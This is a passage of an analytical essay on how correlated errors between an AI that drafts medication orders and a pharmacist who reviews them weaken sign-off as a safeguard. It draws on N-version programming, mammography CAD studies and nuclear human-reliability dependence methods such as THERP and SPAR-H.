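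In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents writing the programs instead of students. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, they tested 48 programs from 23 models and found many shared failures, mostly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which majority votes among five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. It also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a hospital that upgrades both its drafting AI and its checking AI could end up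 with fewer errors but a lower chance of catching each one.

None of this shows that people are any better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that the covariance between the reviewer and the model matters, not the covariance between reviewers. This is its answer to the objection that people also share textbooks, training and habits, and that Knight and Leveson's programmers were people. Two pharmacists who trained together may make the same mistakes, but either could still be a good check on an AI that makes different ones.

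According to the paper, a person and a model will probably fail on the same cases less often than two models do, because different processes trained them on different data for different purposes. Some of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. These alterations often carry over to other models, sometimes fooling them completely. They measurably affect people only under severe time limits, and even then much less than they affect models.

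This is good evidence that people and models process images differently. It is weaker evidence about medication orders, where nobody is searching for inputs that specifically defeat the AI. Inputs built to exploit a model's peculiarities are about the most favourable test for finding differences between models and people. The covariance in a hospital depends on ordinary orders. Some of these are difficult because the information is incomplete or the right treatment is unclear, and there is no obvious reason why they should be difficult for only the reviewer or only the model.

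*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found considerable similarity between people and language models on short problems about everyday causes and effects. The researchers changed a single word in the problems so that the right answer changed. Both people and models did well on an item in which soup gets warmer, but not on one in which soup is on a table and gets colder. The pattern of errors was also very consistent across the language models. These are small puzzles, not professional decisions, and similar patterns of difficulty don't tell us how large the covariance would be at a pharmacist's desk. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a person and a model make different mistakes just because they learned differently. The similarity is perhaps unsurprising, since much of what language models learn from is text that people wrote.

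Even if the AI and the pharmacist reasoned in different ways, they could both rely on the same wrong information. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two safeguards fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the hospital, the shared cause might be a patient's weight that someone entered incorrectly. Suppose the weight is wrong for just 20 of the 10,000 orders, and both the AI and the pharmacist get all 20 wrong as a result. If their errors on the other orders were independent, and their overall error rates were still 2% and 10%, about 38 wrong orders would get through, compared with 20 if all their errors were independent. A second pharmacist reading the same record would not catch the 20 orders based on the wrong weight either.

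### Measuring the overlap for each pair

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that independence is a property of a pair, so the same reviewer may be a good check on one model and a poor check on another. Having a human or a different vendor's model check the output is therefore not enough to establish independence. The paper reports no new measurements of people and models, and presents the lower overlap between their failures as something to test.

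It proposes measuring the coincident-failure ratio, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors divided by their miss rate on errors planted without using the model. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, a higher ratio means the reviewer tends to miss the model's errors more often than planted ones, and a lower ratio means the reviewer's and model's weaknesses complement each other. If the hospital planted errors in a random sample of orders and the pharmacist missed 10% of them, the ratio would be 32.5% / 10% = 3.25. Testing the pharmacist only on planted errors would therefore overstate the catch rate on real ones. The test should also match how the pharmacist will work, because seeing the AI's draft first can change what they miss.

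The paper recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of error, since a reviewer might be independent of the model on some types but not on others, and measuring again whenever the model changes. This is sensible, but the separate ratios can mislead when read without the miss rates. In the hospital, the ratio is exactly 1 for both easy orders (5% / 5%) and hard orders (55% / 55%), because the AI and the pharmacist err independently within each group. Over all orders, it is 3.25. The hospital can add the 4.5 wrong orders from the easy group to the 60.5 from the hard group and get the correct total of 65. But if it multiplies the overall error rates because both ratios are 1, it will get 20 again.

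## What changes when the reviewer sees the model's output first

The estimate of 65 wrong orders is based on a pharmacist who decides each case without seeing the AI's draft. At a real sign-off step, the pharmacist sees the draft before deciding, which can prevent mistakes when the draft is right but cause new ones when it is wrong.

Strigini and colleagues ran into this problem with the X-ray software. They first modelled the specialist and the software as separate safeguards, found they couldn't defend that model, and replaced it with one that assumes much less.

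### Why the parallel diagram failed

The first model was the block diagram from earlier, with noticing in parallel and judging in series. It describes a specialist who reads the film before looking at the software's marks. If the three blocks fail independently, the chance of a missed cancer can be calculated from their three failure rates. A hospital could take two of these rates from the abundant data on specialists who work without software.

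Strigini and colleagues doubted nearly all of the diagram's assumptions. Specialists might look at the film and the marks together, perhaps without realising it, since that is quicker and the clinic may not prevent it. Even those who look at the film first may judge a feature differently if the software has marked it. Specialists may also notice and judge a feature in a single act, in which case nobody can record what they noticed before they judged it, or measure the two rates separately. The paper suggests designing the procedure so that the assumptions hold, but it doesn't rely on the diagram without evidence that they do.

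Radpour's argument for AI as a second layer relies on the same parallel logic. Radpour expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated as long as the AI only advises. But the X-ray software also only advises, and that was not enough to justify assuming uncorrelated errors.

### Two error rates for the reviewer

The replacement model says nothing about how the specialist works. It divides cancers into those the software marked and those it missed, and asks how often the specialist fails in each group. Here p is the probability that the software misses a cancer, q is the probability that the specialist then misses it too, and s is the probability that the specialist misses a cancer that the software marked. Every cancer belongs to one group or the other, so

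P(system wrong) = (1 − p) × s + p × q.

This is the sum that gave the share of wrong final decisions in the hospital, and it does not include the unaided error rate, u. Some pair of values for q and s describes the result whatever effect the marks have on the specialist, but someone has to measure both rates while the specialist is using the software.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with p gives

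P(system wrong) = s + p × (q − s) = s + p × t,

where t is short for q − s. If t is 1, the specialist is right exactly when the software is right. If t is 0, the specialist does equally well whether the software succeeds or fails. On a graph of system failure against p, the formula is a straight line that starts at s and has slope t.

Some films are harder than others, so p, q and s all vary from film to film. No one can estimate three rates for a film that appears only once. Strigini and colleagues therefore group the films into classes, each containing films with similar values of p, q and s. The overall failure probability is then a weighted sum,

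P(system wrong) = sum over classes of (share of cases in the class) × (s + p × t),

with separate values of s, p and t for each class.

The share of cases in each class is the demand profile. Fewer than 1% of screened women have breast cancer, so a clinical trial has to include a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, and its mix of easy and hard cancers may differ too. Researchers estimate separate rates for each class so that they can replace the trial's shares with the clinic's. This works only if the rates are the same in the clinic, and they may not be, because specialists may behave differently when cancers are rare.

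### A better machine for easy cancers or for hard ones

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented values. They call the orders of magnitude realistic, but the values don't describe any real product.

| | Easy cancers | Hard cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| p, software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
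| q, specialist misses it when the software has missed it | 18% | 90% |
| s, specialist misses it when the software has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| t = q − s | 4 points | 50 points |
| System failure, s + p × t | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Weighting the last row by the trial's shares gives a system failure probability of 0.235, while weighting it by the field's shares gives 0.189. The difference comes entirely from the mix of cancers, since the software and the specialists are the same in both cases.

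Now suppose the software's designers can cut p to a tenth of its value for one class. Doing so for hard cancers reduces the probability of system failure in the field from 0.189 to 0.171. Doing so for easy cancers reduces it only to 0.187, even though they are nine times as common in the field.

Among 10,000 cancers in the field, the software misses 630 easy ones and 410 hard ones. The first improvement removes 567 of the easy misses, and the second removes 369 of the hard ones. Yet the specialist and software together miss about 23 fewer cancers with the first improvement and about 185 fewer with the second. On easy cancers, specialists do almost as well without a mark as with one, so an extra mark seldom changes the outcome. If the designers had only counted the software errors each improvement removed, they would have chosen the wrong one.

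Even with perfect software, specialists would miss 16.6% of cancers, compared with 18.9% with the original software. The 16.6% comes from setting p to zero in the formula, which leaves s, and averaging s over the field's mix. In these cases the specialist sees the cancer marked and still sends the patient home, perhaps because the feature looks harmless. Better marking can't lower this figure unless the specialists' response also changes.

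This floor has to come from the separate classes, because pooling them gives a figure that is too low. Specialists missed 15.7% of all the cancers that the original software marked correctly, but those were mostly easy cancers, and perfect software would mark the hard ones too.

The calculation also assumes that the specialists' behaviour stays the same. Strigini and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive as software improves, which would change the slope of the line. But they think specialists in screening may see too few missed cancers to notice the improvement.

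The averages of s, p and t are not enough to determine the result. As with the unaided errors of the AI and the pharmacist, there is a covariance term:

P(system wrong) = average s + average p × average t + covariance of p and t.

In the field, average p is 10.4% and average t is 8.6 points, so their product adds only 0.9 points to the floor of 16.6%. The covariance adds another 1.4 points, for a total of 18.9%. It is positive here because the software fails most often on the cancers where specialists do much worse without a mark. This covariance measures whether the machine fails more often on cases where its failures are associated with larger increases in the person's error rate, whereas the one in the previous section measured whether two parties find the same cases hard.

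### A high t without any influence

t does not necessarily measure the effect of the software on the specialist. Among hard cancers, the specialist misses 40% of those the software marks and 90% of those it leaves unmarked. The marks may prevent the specialist from missing half of the marked cancers, but the same numbers could arise if the marks had no effect.

For example, the pharmacist who never saw the draft had a q of 32.5% and erred on 935 of the 9,800 orders that the AI got right, so s was 9.5%. The difference, t, is 23 points, and none of it comes from the draft's influence. Among the easy orders alone, or the hard orders alone, t is zero. Only pooling the two groups produces a difference, because the AI's failures are concentrated among the hard orders.

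The class of "hard" cancers could contain a similar mixture. Some might be visible enough that the software and the specialist both tend to find them, while others are so faint that both tend to miss them. If the marks changed nothing within either group, the tenfold improvement on hard cancers would save none of the 185, and system failure would stay at 0.189. Strigini and colleagues first call t an "importance index", but they conclude that "coherence index" would be a better name because t measures how closely the person's successes follow the machine's without explaining why they do.

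Researchers can separate the two explanations by having people judge the same cases with and without the machine's output. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) analysed a trial that did this with 50 specialists. With the software's output, the specialists missed 12.4% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 59.4% of those it hadn't, a difference of 47 points. Without it, they missed 14.0% and 57.1% of the same two groups, a difference of 43 points. Most of the difference was therefore present even when the specialists couldn't see the marks. The marks could still have caused harm, since an average can conceal help on some films and harm on others.

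Shared difficulty and influence can also combine. If a wrongly entered weight leads both the AI and the pharmacist to the same wrong dose, the pharmacist becomes more confident on seeing that the draft matches their own answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this mistake, treating agreement with an AI as independent confirmation even though the two share information. The person's expected error includes an extra term for the shared evidence they counted twice.

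### When sign-off beats the AI alone

The same formula gives the point at which a hospital would make fewer wrong decisions by sending the AI's drafts straight to patients. Suppose seeing the draft leaves the pharmacist's miss probability at q = 32.5% but reduces their error rate on right drafts from 9.5% to s = 1%, because approving a right draft is easier than writing a right order. Both assumptions are invented, and the first is optimistic, since a wrong draft could well mislead the pharmacist.

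Sign-off catches a share 1 − q of the wrong drafts and spoils a share s of the right ones. If both kinds of failure count equally, it reduces the total number of wrong decisions when

p × (1 − q) > (1 − p) × s, which is the same as p > s / (s + 1 − q).

With these values, the break-even point is 0.01 / 0.685, or about 1.5%. The hospital's AI errs on 2% of orders, so sign-off helps, though not by much. The pharmacist catches 135 of the 200 wrong drafts but changes 98 of the 9,800 right ones to wrong ones, which leaves 163 wrong decisions instead of 200.

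If a new AI cut the error rate to 1%, the pharmacist would catch about 68 of the 100 wrong drafts and wrongly change 99 correct ones. That would leave about 132 wrong decisions with the pharmacist and 100 without. The hospital would still be safer than before, but the pharmacist, though no less careful, would be making the results worse.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) is about when a person and an AI have synergy, meaning that together they are more accurate than either alone. Synergy depends on how well each can identify and correct the other's errors. At p = 2%, the hospital has synergy, because the pharmacist alone would make 1,000 mistakes, the AI alone 200 and the pair 163. At p = 1% it doesn't. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes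 people less likely to correct it. The hospital loses synergy even without this effect, when the pharmacist corrects the same share of errors at p = 1% as at p = 2%.

With p at 2%, sign-off would also stop reducing the total if q exceeded 51%. People can do worse than that on difficult questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which confidence was low. When the model was wrong, 61% still adopted its suggestion, and fewer than 30% gave the right answer whether they adopted it or not. Seeing the candidates did not meaningfully improve accuracy on those questions compared with working unaided. Much of this may therefore be due to the questions' difficulty rather than the model's influence, but the break-even point is the same either way.

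If s is 1% for both easy and hard orders, all of the net benefit in the total comes from the hard orders, where the pharmacist is least reliable. On the 9,000 easy orders, the pharmacist catches 85.5 of 90 wrong drafts but spoils 89.1 right ones, so sign-off does slightly more harm than good. On the 1,000 hard orders, the pharmacist catches only 49.5 of 110 wrong drafts but spoils only 8.9 right ones, because there are far fewer to spoil. In practice s is probably higher on hard orders, but sign-off there does more good than harm as long as s stays below about 5.6%.

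Few people would count the two kinds of failure equally. Say that a wrong draft that takes effect does W times as much harm as a right draft that the pharmacist spoils. The break-even point becomes

p > s / (s + W × (1 − q)).

If W is 10, because most spoiled orders are only delayed, sign-off is worthwhile as long as the AI errs on more than about 0.15% of orders, so it is worthwhile on easy orders too. If W is 0.5, perhaps because the drafts are for urgent treatment and delay is the main danger, the break-even point rises to 2.9% and the hospital would do better without sign-off. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, treats a missed cancer in breast screening as a more severe failure than a false recall, but notes that false recalls can seriously harm healthy patients and are expensive. A hospital has to choose a value of W to defend its arrangement, and it is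 better to argue for that value openly than to report only the total, which implicitly sets W to 1.

The AI alone is also not always the relevant alternative. A hospital that has never used AI would want to compare its pharmacist using AI with its pharmacist working alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) presents a method for comparing a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone, using studies that randomly choose the cases in which the person sees a recommendation. In the paper's application, replacing a human judge with either a risk score or a large language model made the classifications worse.

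### Four orders of work for finding hazards

Some AI errors are omissions, which a reviewer can't see in the output. A pharmacist could notice a wrong dose in a medication order. But if an AI drafts a list of hazards for a new machine and leaves one out, the reviewer has to think of the missing hazard themselves, after reading a list that may have convinced them that the subject is covered.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this problem for engineers who analyse the hazards of systems such as a home-care robot for elderly people. An AI trained on general robotics literature might list collisions and mechanical failures but omit the dangers specific to users with dementia. The "competence shadow" is the way such a list narrows what the engineer then considers. Siddique compares four ways of ordering the engineer's and the AI's work, assuming that an engineer alone finds 85%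 of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Order of work | What happens | Hazards found, according to Siddique |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI drafts a list, then the engineer reviews it and adds to it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | The engineers and the AI make separate lists, then a lead analyst merges them | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | The engineer finds the hazards, and the AI only formats, fills in templates and checks references to standards | 84% |
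| Human-initiated exploration | The engineer makes a list, the AI suggests additions, and the engineer accepts or rejects them | 90% |

Serial dependency is the closest to sign-off, and by this account it does worse than having no AI. Of 100 hazards, the AI lists 65 and leaves out 35. An engineer with undiminished ability would find about 30 of those 35, which would bring the total to 95. Siddique reduces that ability by four factors:

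- 0.8, because the AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of
- 0.3, because the engineer spends 70% of the effort checking what the AI wrote
- 0.7, because the engineer keeps only 70% of the findings that the AI didn't also make
- 0.6, because managers see how quickly the AI works and cut the time for analysis by 40%

Multiplied together, these factors leave about 10% of the engineer's ability. The engineer therefore finds 3 of the 35 omitted hazards, bringing the total found to 68. In the notation of the conditional model, p is 35%, s is zero and q is 91%.

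Siddique derives the minimum share of hazards that an AI going first must find for the pair to match the engineer alone. The paper gives this share as 74%, but its formula yields about 84% with the stated values. A direct check supports the higher figure. If the AI found 74% of hazards and the engineer then found 8.6% of the rest, the pair would find only about 76%, which is less than the engineer finds alone.

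In human-initiated exploration, the engineer first finds 85% of the hazards. The AI could find 65% of the remaining 15%, but Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list cuts the AI's contribution by 30% and that the engineer accepts 70% of its suggestions, so the AI adds about 5 points. Tool augmentation loses about a point because the tasks assigned to the AI end up including some real hazard analysis.

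### What the shadow model leaves untested

Siddique describes the values as illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, but the qualitative conclusions are supposed to hold over a wide range of values. For serial dependency, the pair matches the engineer alone if the engineer finds 20 of the 35 hazards that the AI omitted, which requires the engineer to retain about 67% of their normal ability. Siddique's factors leave 10% of that ability, so they could be far too pessimistic without changing the conclusion. But factors of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 would leave 69%, and then letting the AI go first would help slightly.

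Multiplying the factors assumes that each one measures a separate loss. If an engineer fails to think of other kinds of hazard because they spend most of their time checking the AI's entries, the first two factors may count part of the same loss twice. The model also assumes that the share of hazards found is proportional to effort, so that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the hazards. If the most obvious omissions come to mind quickly, an engineer with little time would find a larger share than this.

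Other assumptions make serial dependency look too good. In the formula, s is zero because the engineer keeps every real hazard on the AI's list, and false entries don't count. Siddique cites a test in which four language models wrote scenarios for a standard industrial hazard review, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. An engineer who has to cross out most of a list will probably cross out a few real hazards too. The formula also starts the engineer at 85% on the hazards the AI missed, the same rate as on hazards in general. This assumes independence again, because it uses u in place of q before the shadow has any effect.

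The comparison between the four orders is weaker than it looks in the table. Siddique says that time pressure would also affect an engineer who goes first, but the formula for that order omits this effect. If the same 40% cut reduced the engineer's own list to 51 hazards, the AI's suggestions would raise the total to about 67, and the advantage over letting the AI go first would vanish. With full time in both orders, the total is 90% when the engineer goes first and 70% when the AI does. The benefit of going first therefore depends on the organisation giving engineers enough time.

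The 88% for independent analysis comes from three engineers, while the other rows have one. With one engineer, the formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the engineer found alone. That can't be right if the merged list keeps everything the engineer found. The error arises because the formula subtracts a 12% blind spot common to everyone on top of each party's ordinary misses. With the AI's contribution set to zero, the three engineers still find 88%, so this number reflects the extra engineers, though independent work may well be the best arrangement.

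Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 points on a task outside the AI's abilities. So access to an AI can make professionals perform worse, which makes a large shadow more believable. But as Siddique describes it, the experiment compared kinds of task, so we can't tell from it how the consultants would have done if they had worked first and consulted the AI afterwards.

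Reversing the sequence would have a drawback in the hospital too. Suppose the pharmacist writes every order before seeing the AI's version, and then compares the two. Both are wrong on 65 orders, and the comparison won't reveal the error when their answers match. They disagree on another 1,070, and the AI is right about 935 of these. Always siding with the AI would therefore settle about 87% of the disagreements correctly and leave 200 wrong orders in total. The pharmacist would have to exceed that rate to do better than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem to the same effect, that a rule based only on each party's overall accuracy generally can't outperform both. The pharmacist needs something in the particular order, such as a lab result or a known allergy, that shows which of the two answers is wrong.

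## Estimating dependence when it has not been measured

A hospital that has never measured q still needs a value for it in the safety case. The share of cases on which both parties err can't exceed the smaller of their error rates, p and u, or be less than the larger of zero and p + u − 1. These limits give the range of 0 to 200 wrong orders.

More detailed averages can narrow this range a little. In one version of the hospital's figures, 500 of the hard orders contained 110 of the wrong drafts, and the pharmacist working alone erred on 450 of the same 500. The pharmacist was right on only 50 of these orders, so at least 60 of the 110 wrong drafts must coincide with a pharmacist's error. The upper limit would fall only if the pharmacist made fewer errors than the AI on some kind of order, and only for a pharmacist who decides without seeing the draft, since seeing a wrong draft can cause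 new errors.

An analyst without data has to use judgment to choose a value within the range. The nuclear industry has the most developed methods for this.

### THERP's five levels

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe a method known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. They would rather calculate conditional probabilities from data, but data on how well one person checks another's work are usually missing. In that case the analyst starts with N, the error probability the checker would have if the earlier failure made no difference, and picks one of five levels of dependence. Using the pharmacist's unaided rate of 10% for N gives:

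| Level of dependence | Probability of the second failure, given the first | With N = 10% | Wrong orders that pass, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 46 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 110 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 |

All five formulas have the form N + a × (1 − N), where a is the fraction of the distance from N to certainty that the level covers. The value of a is 5% for low dependence, one seventh (about 14%) for moderate and 50% for high. The 65 wrong orders that resulted from easy and hard cases correspond to a = 25%, between moderate and high.

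Swain and Guttmann spaced the levels to give plausible answers and did not base them on measurements. They rejected a logarithmic scale because its joint probabilities were too small to believe. They also rejected a scale that put low dependence about a quarter of the way to certainty, because the jump from zero to low was too large. They call their final values interim. For the hospital, "low dependence" would mean 36 wrong orders on the logarithmic scale, about 65 on the quarter scale and 29 on the final one. Two analysts who agree about the pharmacist could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of two because they used different scales.

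The formulas also imply that improving the reviewer helps little when dependence is high. If training halved the pharmacist's unaided error rate to 5%, wrong orders would fall from 20 to 10 under zero dependence, but only from 110 to 105 under high dependence. Reducing dependence from high to low without training would cut them from 110 to 29.

### Choosing a level

Swain and Guttmann admit there are no set rules for telling low, moderate and high dependence apart. Under their guidelines, dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time and space or serve related functions, and when the people involved are similar in training, status and responsibility. They advise analysts who are in doubt between two levels to take the higher one. They consider zero dependence between a worker and a checker very unusual, and complete dependence unlikely.

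They illustrate the levels with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding in the opposite direction the second time reduces it to low, and waiting a day makes the two attempts essentially independent. But waiting doesn't help much with an ambiguous instruction, which the person will probably misread the same way again. And if a client gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, dependence is complete because the firm has no way to notice the error.

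On this reasoning, the level of dependence varies with the kind of error as well as with the two parties, so the hospital shouldn't choose a single level for its pharmacist. Suppose that 20 of the 200 wrong drafts come from a wrongly recorded weight (complete dependence), 60 from an ambiguous guideline (high dependence) and 120 from slips in calculation (low dependence). About 70 wrong orders would then pass, half of them caused by the guideline. These figures are invented, but writing them down at least gives the analyst's colleagues something specific to dispute.

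Swain and Guttmann use a direct estimate instead of the five levels when they trust it more. In their example, a technician has set up the test equipment wrongly and is about to miscalibrate three instruments. They assume he adjusts the first without suspicion, but that having to adjust the second as well makes him recheck the equipment nine times out of ten. A pharmacist might likewise notice a systematic fault after the same odd dose appears in several drafts, even if no single draft looked suspicious. The five levels would not capture this, because they only relate each failure to the one before it.

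### A second checker in SPAR-H

SPAR-H, a simpler method that NRC analysts use, applies THERP's five levels of dependence to whole episodes, such as diagnosing a leak, rather than to single steps, such as turning a switch. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, argue that this reverses the starting assumption, because dependence is normal within an episode and the analyst has to justify leaving it out. Independence is more likely between episodes, so an analyst who assumes dependence there needs a reason to think that one mistaken view of the situation persisted through both.

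For repeated checking, SPAR-H also requires the analyst to assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third or fourth, unless the analyst records a compelling reason for less. Suppose 20 of the hospital's wrong orders get past the first pharmacist, and two more pharmacists with the same 10% error rate then check them in turn. If the checks were independent, 0.2 wrong orders would remain. With the minimum dependence levels, 4.6 get past the second pharmacist and 2.5 get past the third, about twelve times as many as with independent checks.

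An ordinary sign-off step has only one checker, and the rule sets no minimum for the first checker. Whaley and colleagues also restrict the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they trust each other and don't use a form. A hospital can't cite the rule as evidence that one pharmacist is nearly independent of the AI.

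In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that new information breaks the dependence between human failures. They describe a reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant through an open relief valve during a shutdown. The operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. In the hypothetical accident the NRC analysed, they don't notice the leak and then have 70 minutes to inject more water. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between failing to notice the leak and failing to inject water to zero, because the falling water level would make the pumps malfunction and set off alarms that the operators could not explain away. At a sign-off step, a wrong draft usually sets off no alarm. If the pharmacist has only the draft and the record the AI used, they may see nothing that would correct a mistaken view.

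### Reasons in place of labels

The NRC's newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), has the analyst explain how the first failure makes the second more likely. The analyst checks whether the two tasks share functions or systems, a period of time, personnel, a location or a procedure. If they share none of these, they are independent. Dependence is complete if both tasks use the same procedure, that procedure is the likely reason for the first failure, and there is no chance to recover in between.

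Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. The analyst then goes through a list of specific effects, such as a wrong mental model or a loss of time, and discards those that the first failure would not cause. Time pressure is negligible, for instance, if people have at least four times as long as the second task requires. Each remaining effect gets an impact value, P_d, and the probability of the second failure is

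1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − P_d1) × (1 − P_d2) × …,

where P₂ is its probability without dependence. The analyst can stop there or recalculate the second failure in detail, with the changed conditions built in.

Suppose, again with invented values, that the draft makes the pharmacist less likely to consider a different drug, with an impact of 5%, and that a misleading record used by both the pharmacist and the AI has an impact of 10%. With P₂ at 10%, q is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 23%, and 46 wrong orders pass, the same number as for moderate dependence in THERP. With only the 5% effect, the result would match low dependence exactly, because the two formulas are algebraically the same. The advantage of *IDHEAS-DEP* is that a hospital can see what it would gain by fixing the record. In this case, 17 fewer wrong orders would pass. But the hospital still needs a source for the impact values, and Kichline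 and colleagues derived theirs from the NRC's model of human performance in nuclear plants.

### An attempt to replace THERP's numbers with data

More than four decades after the handbook, Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to estimate a from experiments. They used records of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For pairs of actions in this task, they counted how often a student failed the earlier action (w) and how often the same student failed both (m). The degree of dependence is then

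a = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k)),

where k is the error probability for the later action without dependence, the same quantity as N.

The eight example pairs have values of a from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. If these values are right, between 56 and 200 of the hospital's wrong orders would get through. But each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. One of the two 100% values comes from a single student, who failed both actions and was the only one to fail the earlier one. All eight pairs include at least one joint failure, so these examples can't show how often dependence was absent.

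The choice of k, the error rate without dependence, is a bigger problem. Yang and Park could not obtain it from their data, so they used SPAR-H's standard value of 0.1%. Yet the students failed the earlier actions in these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials. In the pair with the lowest estimate, one of the five students who failed the earlier action also failed the later one. If students would fail the later action 20% of the time regardless of how they did on the earlier one, a is zero for this pair instead of 20%. Some students may also be worse operators than others, which would make failures cluster even if the first had no effect on the second.

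Yang and Park then tested which features of a pair of actions predict dependence. Dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, as THERP's guidelines would suggest. But it was 28 points higher when the actions involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on it are parts of one continuous task. The six features together explained 37% of the variation. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and it gives a hospital no better reason to choose one level over another. But it shows that researchers can estimate *a* from counts of failures if they have enough failures and a measured value of *k*.

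### Floors and layers of protection

Multiplying several human error probabilities can produce a result too low to be credible. Whaley and colleagues point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. If an analyst calculates a one-in-a-million chance that an operator will fail, the chance that the operator has a fatal heart attack is no longer negligible.

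For this reason, some analysts set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to NRC guidance that suggested a minimum of about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower value. With a minimum, wrongly assuming independence is less likely to remove potentially important accidents from the analysis. The minimum also allows for causes that no method includes, such as a poor safety culture.

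Presley and colleagues object to applying the floor everywhere. Two accident sequences assigned a floor of 1 in 100,000 add up to 2 in 100,000, even if the same heart attack would cause both and the true total is 1 in 100,000. A floor can also make a sequence with two or three chances of recovery look as risky as one with four or five, and it doesn't help the plant decide what to improve. They recommend leaving the floor out of the best estimate, then adding it to see whether the decision would change. If it would, the analyst examines the sequences responsible.

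The hospital's most optimistic figure, 20 wrong orders in 10,000, is 200 times the usual floor. Checking it against the floor therefore wouldn't flag it, even though the figure assumes complete independence. Floors matter when someone multiplies the failure probabilities of many safeguards. Engineers in the process industries do this in layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each protective layer fails, and requires the layers to be independent.

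Suppose the AI gets 2% of orders wrong and the hospital credits four layers of protection: a pharmacist who misses 10% of wrong orders, a nurse who misses 5%, an infusion pump whose dose limits miss 1%, and monitoring that misses 10% of the resulting harm. Multiplying these rates gives undetected harm in 1 order in 10 million. Now suppose that 1 order in 10,000 relies on a wrong weight, which causes the AI to make an error that every layer except the monitoring misses. Harm then gets through in about 1 order in 100,000, a hundred times as often.

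A Bayesian network can represent this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. Adding an arrow from "weight is wrong" to each affected layer produces the higher figure. The analyst still has to think of the wrong weight and estimate how often it occurs. If the network leaves it out, the calculation will multiply the layers' failure probabilities as before.

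### Why the beta factor fits poorly

Engineers who deal with shared causes in hardware often use the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables its twin as well. Whaley and colleagues list it among the standard ways to allow for common designs or maintenance that the rest of the model leaves out. If two identical pumps each fail with probability Q, both fail with probability

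β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)².

For a Q of 2% and a β of 10%, this is 0.23%, nearly six times the 0.04% that independence would give. The method is appealing because engineers can take a single number, β, from records of similar equipment instead of trying to list every cause, which nobody could do.

The formula uses a single failure probability, but the AI and the pharmacist have different ones. If 10% of the AI's failures have a shared cause, 20 orders are affected and 38 wrong orders pass in total, as in the earlier example of wrong weights. If 10% of the pharmacist's failures have a shared cause, 100 orders are affected and 109 wrong orders pass. An analyst could choose between the two by convention, but there are no pooled records on similar pairs of pharmacists and AIs from which to take β. The beta factor also treats a shared cause as affecting both components at once, but when a wrong draft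 misleads the pharmacist, the influence runs only from the AI to the pharmacist.

### When the first failure is a model's

Using these methods for sign-off on AI outputs extends them beyond their intended purpose. Their definitions partly allow this. Swain and Guttmann include dependence between system events and people's reactions to them, and Whaley and colleagues say that the earlier event may be a hardware failure. But the guidelines for choosing a level of dependence mostly involve comparing different people or one person's different tasks.

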